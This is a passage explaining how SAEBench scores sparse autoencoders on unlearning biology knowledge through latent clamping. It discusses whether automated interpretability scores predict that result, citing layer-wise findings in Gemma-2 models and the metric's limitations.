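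SAEBench turned this into a score for individual SAEs. The software compares how often each latent fires on biology texts and on general texts from Wikipedia. It discards latents that fire too often on general texts, then picks the few that fire most on biology texts. Whenever one of these latents fires, the software replaces its activation with a negative value. It then tests the model on biology questions and on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history, using only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in every order of the options.

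Stronger suppression usually removes more knowledge but causes more damage elsewhere. The benchmark tries 16 combinations of settings and applies a strict rule to choose between them. If $F(s)$ is accuracy on the biology questions under setting $s$, and $R(s)$ is accuracy on the other subjects, the result is

$$\min_{s\,:\,R(s) > 0.99} F(s)$$

Lower biology accuracy means more unlearning, so the suite gives such SAEs a higher score. Suppose one setting cuts biology accuracy to 0.40 and leaves accuracy on the other subjects at 0.985, while a weaker setting gives 0.75 and 0.995. Only the weaker setting counts, because the stronger one falls below the limit for the other subjects. An SAE with slightly cleaner latents could stay within the limit at the stronger setting and get a far better score, so small differences near the limit can change the score a lot.

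### What unlearning has in common with the automated score

We can expect some link between the score and unlearning, because a latent that fires only on biology is easy to describe, and suppressing it should do little harm to the model's knowledge of geography. But unlearning has two other requirements that the automated score doesn't measure. The latent must fire on much of the biology text, which favours broad latents over those for single words, and its decoder direction must have the right effect on the model, as in steering. The unlearning test also uses just 10 or 20 latents, so an SAE could do well with a few good biology latents in an otherwise unreadable dictionary.

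Neither of two comparisons in SAEBench suggests that the automated score predicts unlearning. ReLU SAEs trail the newer designs on five of the eight metrics but do about as well at unlearning. The automated score is not one of those five, so this mainly shows that unlearning ranks designs differently from most of the suite. The results by layer are more informative. At the deepest layers that Karvonen and colleagues tested in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the unlearning score was close to zero at every width, from 16,000 latents to a million. The automated score rose with width in the same SAEs, so choosing the SAE with the highest automated score at those layers would not have improved unlearning.

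The unlearning metric is one of the least tested in the suite. Gemma-2-2B answered well enough for a meaningful test on only one of the existing question sets, so each SAE's score reflects a single subject. Chanin left the metric out of the audit because it requires a chat model while the others use base models, so the audit did not measure its noise. This difference also makes any correlation harder to interpret, because a latent may fire somewhat differently after its model has been trained to follow instructions.

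Later work on the technique includes conditional suppression in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), unlearning while the model runs in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), and contrastive SAEs in *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026). Testing a new method on one SAE cannot show whether the automated score predicts unlearning. Finding out would require applying one fixed method to many SAEs from the same model and layer and reporting the automated and unlearning scores for each, preferably with more than one subject to unlearn.
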